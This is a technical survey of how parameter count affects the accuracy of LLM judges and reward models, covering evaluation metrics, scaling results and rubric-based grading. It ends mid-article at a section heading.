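# How model size affects LLM judges and reward models, and how far guidance makes up for it

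## What judges and reward models do, and how their accuracy is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare a language model's outputs. A reward model is trained to score answers, usually so that developers can train another model on the scores. Both stand in for human graders. Developers need them because much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check the result of a sum, but a person or a model has to read a travel post about Hawaii to judge its quality.

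Price is the main reason the judge is now so often a model rather than a person. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of a label from a frontier model at less than a cent. Large judges also cost more to run than small ones, and a training run may call the judge on every answer and every criterion, so developers would like to use the smallest judge that works well enough. How much accuracy they lose with a smaller judge, and how much of it they can recover by giving that judge guidance, are empirical questions whose answers depend a good deal on how one measures accuracy.

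### Where the grades go

Many benchmarks now use models to grade answers. For *PRBench*, a test of professional reasoning, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts write 1,100 legal and financial tasks and 19,356 criteria for good answers. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked the answers of 20 chat models against those criteria.

A grader can also pick the best of several answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The answering model's weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader's mistake does more damage here than on a benchmark because the policy learns from it.

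### What goes in and what comes out

A scalar reward model takes a question and one answer, and returns a single number and no text. To build one, developers usually start from an ordinary language model and attach a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked one as better. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics:

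P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If r_A = 2.0 and r_B = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, the model's predicted probability that A wins. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if A won and 1.70 if B won. If B won, the training step lowers r_A and raises r_B.

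The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 express the same preference as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 12 therefore does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that one should test such a model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration (whether answers it gives an 82% chance of winning do win 82% of the time) and its behaviour in use.

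A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the set-up formally: the model takes a question and two answers, and writes a passage containing its choice of A or B. The passage can be very short. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that outputs only the verdict and one that reasons first. The RM-R1 models write their own list of criteria before judging answers to a chat question, and solve the problem themselves before judging answers to a maths question.

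A prompted LLM judge looks the same from the outside, but its user relies on instructions instead of training it for the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the length and order of the answers, and finish with A, B or a tie. One can also read off the probability that the model assigns to the label "A" without having it write out a judgment. *GRAM* (2025) uses this probability to train its generative reward model.

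### One answer at a time, or two side by side

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives a score, or a yes or no on a single criterion. Scalar reward models are pointwise by design, but researchers mostly test them on pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024), for instance, has the reward model score each answer separately and counts the higher-scoring answer as the model's choice.

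In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 20 models takes 190 pairs per question. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the scores may miss fine differences and may shift with a different judge. A pairwise verdict also reduces everything to one choice, so Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a separate verdict on each criterion. These verdicts show which part of an answer failed, and answers can still be compared by their weighted totals.

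The order of the two answers can also sway a pairwise judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. An unbiased judge would choose the answer shown first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Qwen still gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is right. The usual remedy is to ask the judge again with the order swapped and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

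### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges comes from a study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with the humans about as often as they agreed with one another, but the agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are treated.

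Agreement also rose from 70% when the answers came from closely matched models to nearly 100% when they came from very unequal ones. Measured accuracy therefore depends partly on the test set, and every judge scores higher on a benchmark full of easy pairs.

The study also found many faults. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Padding a list with a reworded copy of itself fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case, the answers it was judging misled it on a problem it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve the problem first and put its own solution into the judging prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20. Some of these faults have since faded.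 Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they tested only one prompt.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer labelled better. Guessing gives 50%, so a judge at 75% is only halfway between chance and a perfect score. The chance level depends on the format. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark than on the original RewardBench. They set out to collect harder questions, which surely explains part of the drop. But some of it may come from the format alone, because most cases in the new benchmark have one good answer and three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing gives 25%. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the judge failed on close calls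 or on obvious ones.

Plain accuracy can be badly misleading for pointwise verdicts, because one label is often rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test set of 1,000 answers, of which 83 break a safety rule. A judge that passed every answer would be right 91.7% of the time. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, would be much lower. The F1 score for a label is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct uses of the label, FP the number of wrong uses, and FN the number of cases the judge missed. The judge that passes everything gets 0.96 on "safe" and 0 on "violation", so its macro-F1 is 0.48.

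Macro-F1 still depends on the share of violations in the test set, and it can rank the worse judge higher. In the same test set, judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless answers, while judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has the higher macro-F1, 0.71 against 0.68, but A is better for comparing how often two models break the rule. The difference a judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, and that gap is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, for pointwise judges. They consider plain accuracy sufficient for pairwise judges, where the labels are balanced anyway.

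Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement that two graders would reach by chance given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 85% of answers. If both use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If both call 90% of the answers correct, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes this as the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. Kappa alone does not show whether a low value comes from a poor judge or from a test set in which most answers have the same label.

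Researchers sometimes read too much into the gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 and attributes the gap to one category dominating, but kappa would be 0.60 even with two perfectly balanced labels. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons with a kappa of only 0.511, and they attribute such gaps to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, since two balanced labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, because their accuracy figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them.

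A judge's agreement with human experts is easier to interpret alongside the experts' agreement with each other. On PRBench, o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.603 and a macro-F1 of 0.801 against the experts, who reached 0.589 and 0.813 against each other. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves, but there was still a lot of disagreement in both comparisons.

### What the judge agrees with

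All of these measures compare the judge's output with a label, and the source of that label matters a great deal. The label may record which answer people preferred, which answer is correct (if a calculation or program can check that), or a larger model's verdict.

A judge that agrees with human preferences shares people's tastes, including their weakness for confident wrong answers, but it can't necessarily tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.8% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark objective correctness, the same two judges scored 66.4% and 95.6%.

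A judge's agreement with a larger model measures how well it imitates that model. Xie and colleagues score small judges against GPT-4o's labels, which they call an operational target rather than human truth. They also checked 600 of the labels by hand and found 90.9% agreement, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

Raychev and colleagues measure their smaller creative-writing judges against human preferences only indirectly. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, "Gold", on Reddit votes on pairs of stories, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on Gold's verdicts and scored them against Gold. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with Gold on 83.2% of pairs. This figure doesn't determine how often the small judge agrees with the voters, but it does set limits, because the two test sets share their story pairs. The small judge would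 match the votes about 96% of the time if it disagreed with Gold only where Gold is wrong, and about 62% if it disagreed only where Gold is right. If its disagreements were independent of Gold's errors, it would match them 69% of the time.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias does not. If a small judge has copied a bias from a large one, that bias isn't counted as an error, because the small judge's accuracy is measured against the large judge's verdicts.

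### What "size" means

Size here means parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model. A model marked 0.6B has 600 million of them. Developers of open-weight models publish this number, often in the model's name, but most companies that sell closed models do not. The comparison by Chen and colleagues, for example, labels its open models with sizes from 7B to 340B but gives no size for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

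Price is a poor substitute for parameter count as a measure of model size. In April 2026, according to Norman and colleagues, a million input tokens cost $0.20 on Qwen 3 8B and $0.15 on GPT-oss 120B, a model with 15 times as many parameters. From names such as "mini", readers can tell which of a company's models is smaller, but not by how much. The cleanest evidence on size therefore comes from open families such as Qwen3, which come in several sizes, although Raychev and colleagues note that even these models may differ in more than their parameter counts.

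### Guidance, recovery and the remaining gap

Auxiliary guidance is anything that the judge receives beyond the question and the answer. The main kinds are these:

- A rubric lists the criteria, often with weights, that a good answer to the particular question must meet.
- A reference answer gives the judge a correct or exemplary answer for comparison.
- A critique points out the faults and merits of the answer before the judge decides.
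- General principles, such as the written constitution that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, set standards for every question at once.
- Sample judgements demonstrate how to apply the grading scale.
- Privileged information is guidance that the judge sees and the judged model does not, such as a worked solution.

Longer reasoning and repeated votes are also meant to make up for a judge's small size, though they add computation rather than outside information. Training a small judge on a large one's verdicts has the same purpose.

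Two numbers describe how well any of this works. The recovery ratio is the small judge's gain from guidance, divided by the unguided gap between the small and the large judge. The remaining gap is the difference between the two when both have the same guidance. Take these invented figures:

| | Small judge | Large judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| With guidance | 72% | 86% | 14 points |

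With guidance, the small judge gains 12 of the 15 points that separated it from the unguided large judge, so the recovery ratio is 80%. Size still matters, though, because the large judge can be given the same guidance, and then the gap only narrows from 15 points to 14. Relative to the large judge, the small judge's error rate even rises, from 1.6 times as many mistakes (40 in 100 against 25) to twice as many (28 against 14).

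The recovery ratio is the right measure for a team that runs a large judge without guidance and wants to save money, while the remaining gap is the right one for a team that already has good rubrics and wonders whether the large judge is still worth its price.

The ratio is also sensitive to chance when the unguided gap is small. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues score between 78.8% and 85.1%, so a chance change of one point in the guided score shifts the ratio by about 16 percentage points, even when the worst judge is compared with the best. On JudgeBench, where scores range from 64.5% to 96.4%, the same change shifts it by about 3 points.

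## How judging accuracy changes with model size

The recovery ratio depends on the accuracy gap between a small and a large judge without guidance, and published comparisons differ on the size of that gap and sometimes on which judge is more accurate. Chen and colleagues point to two developers, InternLM and Skywork, whose scalar reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored higher than their models with 20 or 27 billion. In contrast, the RM-R1 judges, which write out their reasoning before deciding, improve steadily from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. Larger judges are usually more accurate, but the advantage depends heavily on the subject, and a better base model or training set often improves accuracy more than a step up in size.

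### When the smaller model wins

Chen and colleagues used three benchmarks. RewardBench contains pairs of answers from chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content when the answers also vary in style. RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios, and part of it requires the judge to pick the best of several answers.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
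|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B (scalar) | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2 20B (scalar) | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.8 |
| Skywork 8B (scalar) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| Skywork 27B (scalar) | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| RM-R1 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 14B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

(The averages are plain means of the three scores. For InternLM2 20B and Skywork 8B they differ by 0.2 from the printed ones.)

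The two InternLM2 models are practically tied, and the larger one is ahead on two of the three benchmarks. The Skywork models differ in family as well as size, because the 8B model is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 27B model on Google's Gemma 2. Later results also weaken the Skywork comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of both models on seven benchmarks. The 27B model averaged 71.2% and the 8B model 69.1%, and the 27B model was also ahead on RMB.

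The InternLM2 result is harder to dismiss, because the 7B model again scored slightly higher than the 20B one, 62.5% to 61.3%, on a maths benchmark in *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Simply taking the most common answer beat both. Nearly tripling the size therefore did not improve accuracy in at least one model family, and the cause is unclear.

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes in two stages. First, each model learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted these, and OpenAI's o3, given the correct verdicts, rewrote the roughly one quarter that had reached the wrong one. Then each model judged 64,000 pairs and received a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size on all three benchmarks, which is more convincing than a rise in the average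 alone.

Chen and colleagues go too far in considering this strong support for a scaling law. They fitted a straight line to each model's relative improvement from training, then extended it to 3B and 72B without training models of those sizes. A line has two free parameters, so fitting one to three points is a very weak test.

Extrapolating the average accuracies beyond 32B gives only a rough estimate. A 72B model would reach 88.8% if accuracy kept rising by the same amount per billion parameters as between 14B and 32B, but 84.5% if it rose by the same amount per doubling of model size. The measured points fit the second pattern better, though accuracy could still level off soon after 32B. A second RM-R1 series, which starts from Qwen models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scores 69.2%, 79.6% and 81.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first increase in size.

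Larger models do not always gain more from training. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 judgements with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, the 4B model rose from 74.0% to 80.6%, the 8B model from 72.4% to 81.4%, and the 14B model from 81.5% to 84.0%. Training cut the gap between the smallest and largest models from 7.5 points to 3.4. The 14B model may have gained the least because it had less left to learn. The R3 judges see a rubric in the prompt, so these scores are not strictly unguided, but they contradict a general rule that training widens the gap.

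### Where extra size helps

Comparing ordinary language models that are prompted to judge, but not trained for it, avoids differences in reward-model training. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 scored 70.4% on RewardBench at 8B, 84.0% at 70B and 84.1% at 405B. The average barely changed from 70B to 405B, but accuracy rose 4.4 points on difficult chat pairs and fell 5.2 points on safety pairs. The 8B model did no better than guessing on the difficult chat pairs (48.5%).

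Liu and colleagues' second generation of Skywork reward models allows a finer comparison across sizes. They trained seven scalar models from two families on the same 26 million preference pairs.

| Base model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
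| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

The average scores rise with each increase in model size. On JudgeBench, however, the 4B Qwen3 model scores below the 1.7B one, though this may well be noise. All the coding scores are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that there are only 42 coding pairs, and the coding score fell by the equivalent of two pairs. Because the overall score is the unweighted average of four subjects, those two pairs account for about a third of the overall drop.

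The benefit of a larger Qwen3 model varied by subject and difficulty. The 8B model scored 21.6 points higher than the 0.6B model on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, but only 5.4 points higher on the maths part. On RM-Bench's easy setting, the 0.6B model scored 90.3% and the 8B model 91.9%. On the hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, they scored 54.8% and 70.1% respectively.

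In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at larger sizes, training 7B and 72B scalar reward models on three public preference datasets. They adjusted the test scores for answer length and formatting. The table gives the 72B model's accuracy minus the 7B model's, in percentage points.

| Test | 7,000 training pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
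| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +1.4 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| Maths (MATH, pairs from PPE) | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Maths (MATH, pairs from RM-Bench) | +2.1 | +1.6 | +11.3 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | −1.7 | +5.3 | +7.2 |
| Well-written but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | +4.3 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Harmlessness (RMB, labels by GPT-4) | −3.3 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

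A tenfold increase in parameters reliably improves judgements that depend on knowledge. It does little to improve agreement with human votes, and the larger model is slightly worse on harmlessness. The two maths rows use problems from the same collection but give conflicting results, so a single maths score is weak evidence of how size affects accuracy. On knowledge, science and programming, the 72B model's advantage is greatest with the largest dataset. The three datasets also differ in content, so the number of pairs may not be the only reason.

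### Fitted scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how performance changes with size or data. An early one for reward models comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022):

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the preference dataset. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many parameters add 1.6 percentage points and ten times as much data adds 3.5. The formula describes only Anthropic's helpfulness data. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and the Anthropic team found no simple formula. The gain from parameters on the helpfulness data is close to a later result from Wang and colleagues, who found that going from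 7B to 72B, also a roughly tenfold increase, added 1.4 to 2.0 points on human votes. The two tests are different, so the match may be a coincidence.

Later work mostly fits the loss instead, which also reflects how confident the model was. The usual form is a power law, L = β·Xᵅ, where X is the number of parameters or training examples and α is negative. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained five models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters and obtained

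L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

where N is the parameter count. The fit is very close (R² = 0.989), but the curve is shallow: doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 9.3%.

That loss also comes from an unusual first stage of training, in which the models, named POLAR, learn to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. They learn human preferences only afterwards, and when judging they compare an answer with a reference answer. A lower loss in the first stage need not make their judgments more accurate. The formula would predict a 5.6% lower loss for the 7B model than for the 1.8B model, yet Dou and colleagues found that the finished models predicted human preferences about equally well. The 7B model did train better policies, so the accuracy test may have missed a real difference.

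WorldPM covers a much wider range of sizes. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as labels. Their power laws describe what happens as one model sees more training data. They are not laws in model size, for which three sizes would be too few anyway. Size decides whether a power law appears at all:

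- On adversarial tests, which contain planted errors or polished but irrelevant answers, the loss fell as a power law at all three sizes.
- On objective tests with checkable answers, the 1.5B model didn't improve on any of the six. The 7B model improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including GPQA. Only the 72B model improved throughout.
- On subjective tests, where the labels are preferences, more data didn't help at any size. The 1.5B model stood apart from the other two, but 7B and 72B were about equal.

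Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. More data and more parameters both weakened this preference for length, so a larger judge can lose points on a test whose labels reward long answers. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the 72B model beat the 7B model on human labels, but still not on GPT-4's. The adjustment did not explain why more training data did not help.

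*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a more recent fit for reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, but it predicts the reward gained by optimising against these models, not how often their verdicts are right.

### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

Judging can be easier than solving. For example, a judge can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But many questions have no such shortcut, and a judge comparing two different answers to a chemistry question may need to know the chemistry. If so, small judges should fail mainly on problems they can't solve themselves.

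The AceMath experiments of 2024 fit this expectation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained reward models from 0.5B to 32B on maths solutions. For each test problem, they drew eight solutions at random from a pool written by eight language models, and measured how often the solution the reward model scored highest was correct. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, models of every size improved steadily with more training data. On three harder sets of college-level or olympiad problems, the 0.5B and 1.5B models barely improved with more data, while the 14B and 32B models kept improving.

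Their finished 7B and 72B reward models show a similar pattern. The 72B model was ahead by only 0.6 points on GSM8K and by 6.2 on MMLU STEM, a test of science and maths knowledge. But on GSM8K, even a perfect judge would have scored only 2.2 points more than the 7B model. The 72B model closed 26% of the gap between the 7B model and a perfect judge on GSM8K, 20% on the olympiad problems and 41% on MMLU STEM. By that measure, the advantage of size is largest on the test that needs the most knowledge, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and doesn't follow the difficulty of the maths.

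The newer Skywork models fit the expectation less well. On JudgeBench's maths pairs, the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models both scored 82.1%, and the 3B Llama model scored 87.5%, the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort. A scalar reward model doesn't write out its reasoning, and it seems unlikely that a 0.6B model can solve most of these problems in a single pass. It has more probably learned from millions of training pairs what faulty maths tends to look like. The 3B model doesn't match o3-mini in every subject. On the coding pairs, it scored 59.5% and o3-mini scored 100%.

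For judges that reason in writing, skill at maths seems to matter more than size. On RM-Bench's maths pairs, the RM-R1 judges built from Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 67.0% at 7B and 80.2% at 32B. The 7B judge built from a model with DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning scored 83.9%, more than the 32B judge, but it did worse than the other 7B judge on chat and safety. The R3 judges scored between 93.0% and 93.8% on the same maths pairs at 4B, 8B and 14B, so size made almost no difference.

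Being able to solve a problem helps a judge grade answers to it, but a judge that can't solve the problem can often still reject a wrong answer with recognisable flaws. A judge can also get the verdict wrong on a problem it can solve. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 misjudged an answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately. The comparisons above suggest that training can give a small judge much of the mathematical skill it needs, while factual knowledge depends more on the number of parameters. However, they only compare average scores. A direct test would have each judge solve the same problems it grades and check whether its wrong verdicts fall on the ones it can't solve.

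### Base model, training data and saturated benchmarks

The choice of base model can matter more than a large difference in size. Liu and colleagues trained two 8B Skywork models on the same data, and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 6.5 points higher on average than the one built on Qwen3. Going from 1.7B to 8B within the Qwen3 family added only 4.1 points. The gains shrink with each step up in size in the Qwen3 series (4.3, 2.6 and 1.5 points) but grow in the Llama series (4.8 points from 1B to 3B, then 8.7 from 3B to 8B). The Llama 8B model comes from a different release than the smaller two, which may account for some of the 8.7-point gain.

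Training data has a similarly large effect. The 1.7B Skywork model averaged 75.2%, against 73.8% for INF-ORM, a 70B model that was previously the best open reward model. Liu and colleagues write that this effectively bridges the size gap, but the smaller model also had newer training data. They trained nothing above 8B, partly because of the cost, so they have no 70B model trained on the new data to compare it with. The same limitation applies when a guided small judge matches an unguided large one. INF-ORM still scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, by 8.2 points on the latter.

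The quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve Liu and colleagues' starting model, but about 290,000 pairs from an early version of their filtered collection were enough for an 8B model to beat the previous best 70B model on average. Filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points in one experiment, whereas filtering by people added 2.3.

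In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for code on pairs built from 24,000 problems with verified tests, counting a program as correct only if it passed every test. Their model beat earlier reward models by 3.3 points on RM-Bench's code pairs. A strong general reward model can't replace such data. When Zhu and colleagues had the 8B Qwen3 Skywork model choose among eight programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, it reached 37.7%, against 43.6% for a method that generates and runs tests.

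The training method affects accuracy even when the base model stays the same. Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.9% on RM-Bench without training as a judge, 70.2% with the RM-R1 method and 75.2% with the R3 method. This 16-point range at one size is nearly twice the 8.9-point gap between RM-R1's 7B and 32B judges on the same benchmark.

Saturated benchmarks, on which most models already score close to the maximum, hide differences in accuracy between model sizes. The 4B and 8B Qwen3 Skywork models differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench and by 2.7 on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues found that, among 31 open reward models, scores rising from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench did not reliably go with better results elsewhere. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the ranking provided less independent evidence than a ranking of 20 unrelated models would.

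Small commercial models can be excellent judges, but their parameter counts are unpublished, so their results provide little evidence of how size affects accuracy. In Anugraha and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored 75.7% on RM-Bench and o4-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 86.2%. On PRBench, o4-mini matched the experts' level of agreement, but it was given the experts' own criteria.

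## Rubrics: what a checklist does for judges of different sizes

A rubric can supply some of the knowledge a small judge lacks. A judge that doesn't know which scan best detects stones in the ureter can still check whether an answer names the scan given in the rubric. If factual knowledge is a large part of what extra parameters add, rubrics should help small judges the most, and in one large test on medical answers they did. But small judges are also less skilled at applying even a single criterion. How much this reduces their accuracy depends on how much the answers differ.

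### From a list of criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7B policy on medical and science questions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o write a separate rubric for each question. The writing model saw the question and a reference answer, and its instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. There are four classes of criteria:

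- Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and have a weight of 5.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, with a weight of 3 or 4.
- Optional criteria cover style and extra depth, with a weight of 1 or 2.
- Pitfalls describe common mistakes, with a weight of −1 or −2.

The rubrics for the roughly 20,000 medical questions have 7.5 criteria on average.

The judge then reads the question, the answer and the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of getting a score from it. In the first, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and a program computes the weighted sum:

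r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 for a yes from the judge and 0 for a no. In the second method, the judge sees all the criteria and weights at once and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge balances the criteria itself. The baseline for both methods is a rating on the same scale without a rubric.

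### One answer scored by hand

An example rubric in the paper, on sodium bicarbonate, has seven criteria with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 and −1. Suppose an answer meets both criteria worth 5, the one worth 4 and one of those worth 3. It misses the other 3 and the 2, and it makes the mistake described in the pitfall. Its score is

r = (5 + 5 + 4 + 3 − 1) / (5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 − 1) = 16/21 = 0.76

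The formula has a small flaw. A perfect answer scores 22/21, because the pitfall's negative weight lowers the denominator even when the answer avoids the pitfall. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) avoids this by dividing by the positive weights only. Xie and colleagues treat avoiding a pitfall as a criterion to meet and use the absolute value of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues also phrased pitfalls positively for their training runs. They replaced the individual weights with one per class: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and, in the first version of the paper, 0.8 for pitfalls.

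| Scoring rule | This answer | A perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as written | 16/21 = 0.76 | 22/21 = 1.05 |
| Divide by positive weights only | 16/22 = 0.73 | 1 |
| Absolute weights, pitfall avoided = 1 | 17/23 = 0.74 | 1 |
| One weight per class | 3.4/5.2 = 0.65 | 1 |

The same seven verdicts give scores between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the weights. A uniform shift in scores does no harm during training, because the optimiser compares answers to the same question, but changing the weights can also change which answer scores highest.

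A weighted sum also can't treat a criterion as indispensable. The instructions for writing rubrics describe an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the answer invalid. Yet an answer that misses one essential criterion and meets every other criterion scores 17/21, or 0.81, which is higher than the 0.76 of the answer above that meets both essential criteria. A judge that gives a holistic rating can penalize the omission more heavily.

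Holistic ratings trained better policies than weighted sums. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and rubrics by o3-mini, the policy trained on holistic ratings scored 31.1% on a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, against 25.6% for the weighted sum. With rubrics by GPT-4o, the figures were 31.9% and 29.8%. Plain ratings, given without a rubric, led to a score of 24.9%, only slightly below the weighted sum with o3-mini's rubrics. *Rubrics as rewards*, a summary by Scale AI, where the researchers work, concludes that it is better to trust a capable judge's overall view than a simple formula. This comparison used only one judge, and the conclusion may not hold for a less capable one, which could be worse at balancing seven or more criteria.

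### Which judges gain the most

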